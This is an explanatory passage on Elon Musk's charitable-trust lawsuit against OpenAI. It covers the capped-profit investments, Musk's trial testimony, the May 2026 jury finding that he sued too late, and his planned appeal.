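Musk was the only objector whose case reached trial. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use the money only for a particular charitable purpose) and that OpenAI's leaders had broken it to enrich themselves. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

Musk had first tried to prevent the restructuring. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to grant an injunction because whether a trust existed at all remained "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough to justify an injunction. But she offered an early trial, given the public interest at stake.

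At the trial, Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments were not a problem because they were capped (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is", according to *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026). With a "super high" cap, he added, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

This is hard to turn into a test. OpenAI's highest multiple, 100x, belonged to the first round, which Musk apparently accepted. Microsoft's 2023 investment had an initial multiple of only 6x, but a ceiling of $60 billion. OpenAI therefore became less like an ordinary for-profit over time if judged by the multiple, but more like one if judged by the total amount. The total seems the better measure of how much investors could receive before the charity got the residual, but press accounts of Musk's testimony don't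 show which measure he had in mind.

Musk also had a legal reason not to object to the early deals. He had three years to sue once he knew, or should have known, about a breach, and he sued in 2024. That was far too late if the 2019 partnership had already broken the trust, but he might have been in time if capped investments were acceptable and the breach came only with the much larger deal of 2023. The second view helped his case, but that doesn't mean he was insincere.

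The August 2018 term sheet was also awkward for Musk because it showed that Altman had told him about the for-profit plan six years before he sued. Musk testified, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026), which misdates the term sheet to 2017.

Microsoft's lawyer produced a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said Altman had reassured him afterwards, but the post made it hard to argue that Musk had first become suspicious years later.

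On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them.

The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI ever held Musk's donations in trust, whether the capped-profit structure was consistent with such a trust and, if so, how high a cap could go. It also didn't decide whether the charity got a fair price for its residual. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, describe the verdict as a statement about timing, not purpose, and think the case illustrates how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Other donors are unlikely to get an answer where Musk couldn't, since he was unusually well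 funded and had a personal connection to the charity.

Musk wrote the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if he won, the appeal would probably lead to another trial rather than the return of the caps.

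Musk's appeal may also have to wait, because the trial covered only three of his dozens of claims and a party normally can't appeal until the court has dealt with all of them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal sooner, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. In July the judge issued an order that could lead her to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). As of early December 2026, there seems to be no clear public report that Musk has filed the appeal.
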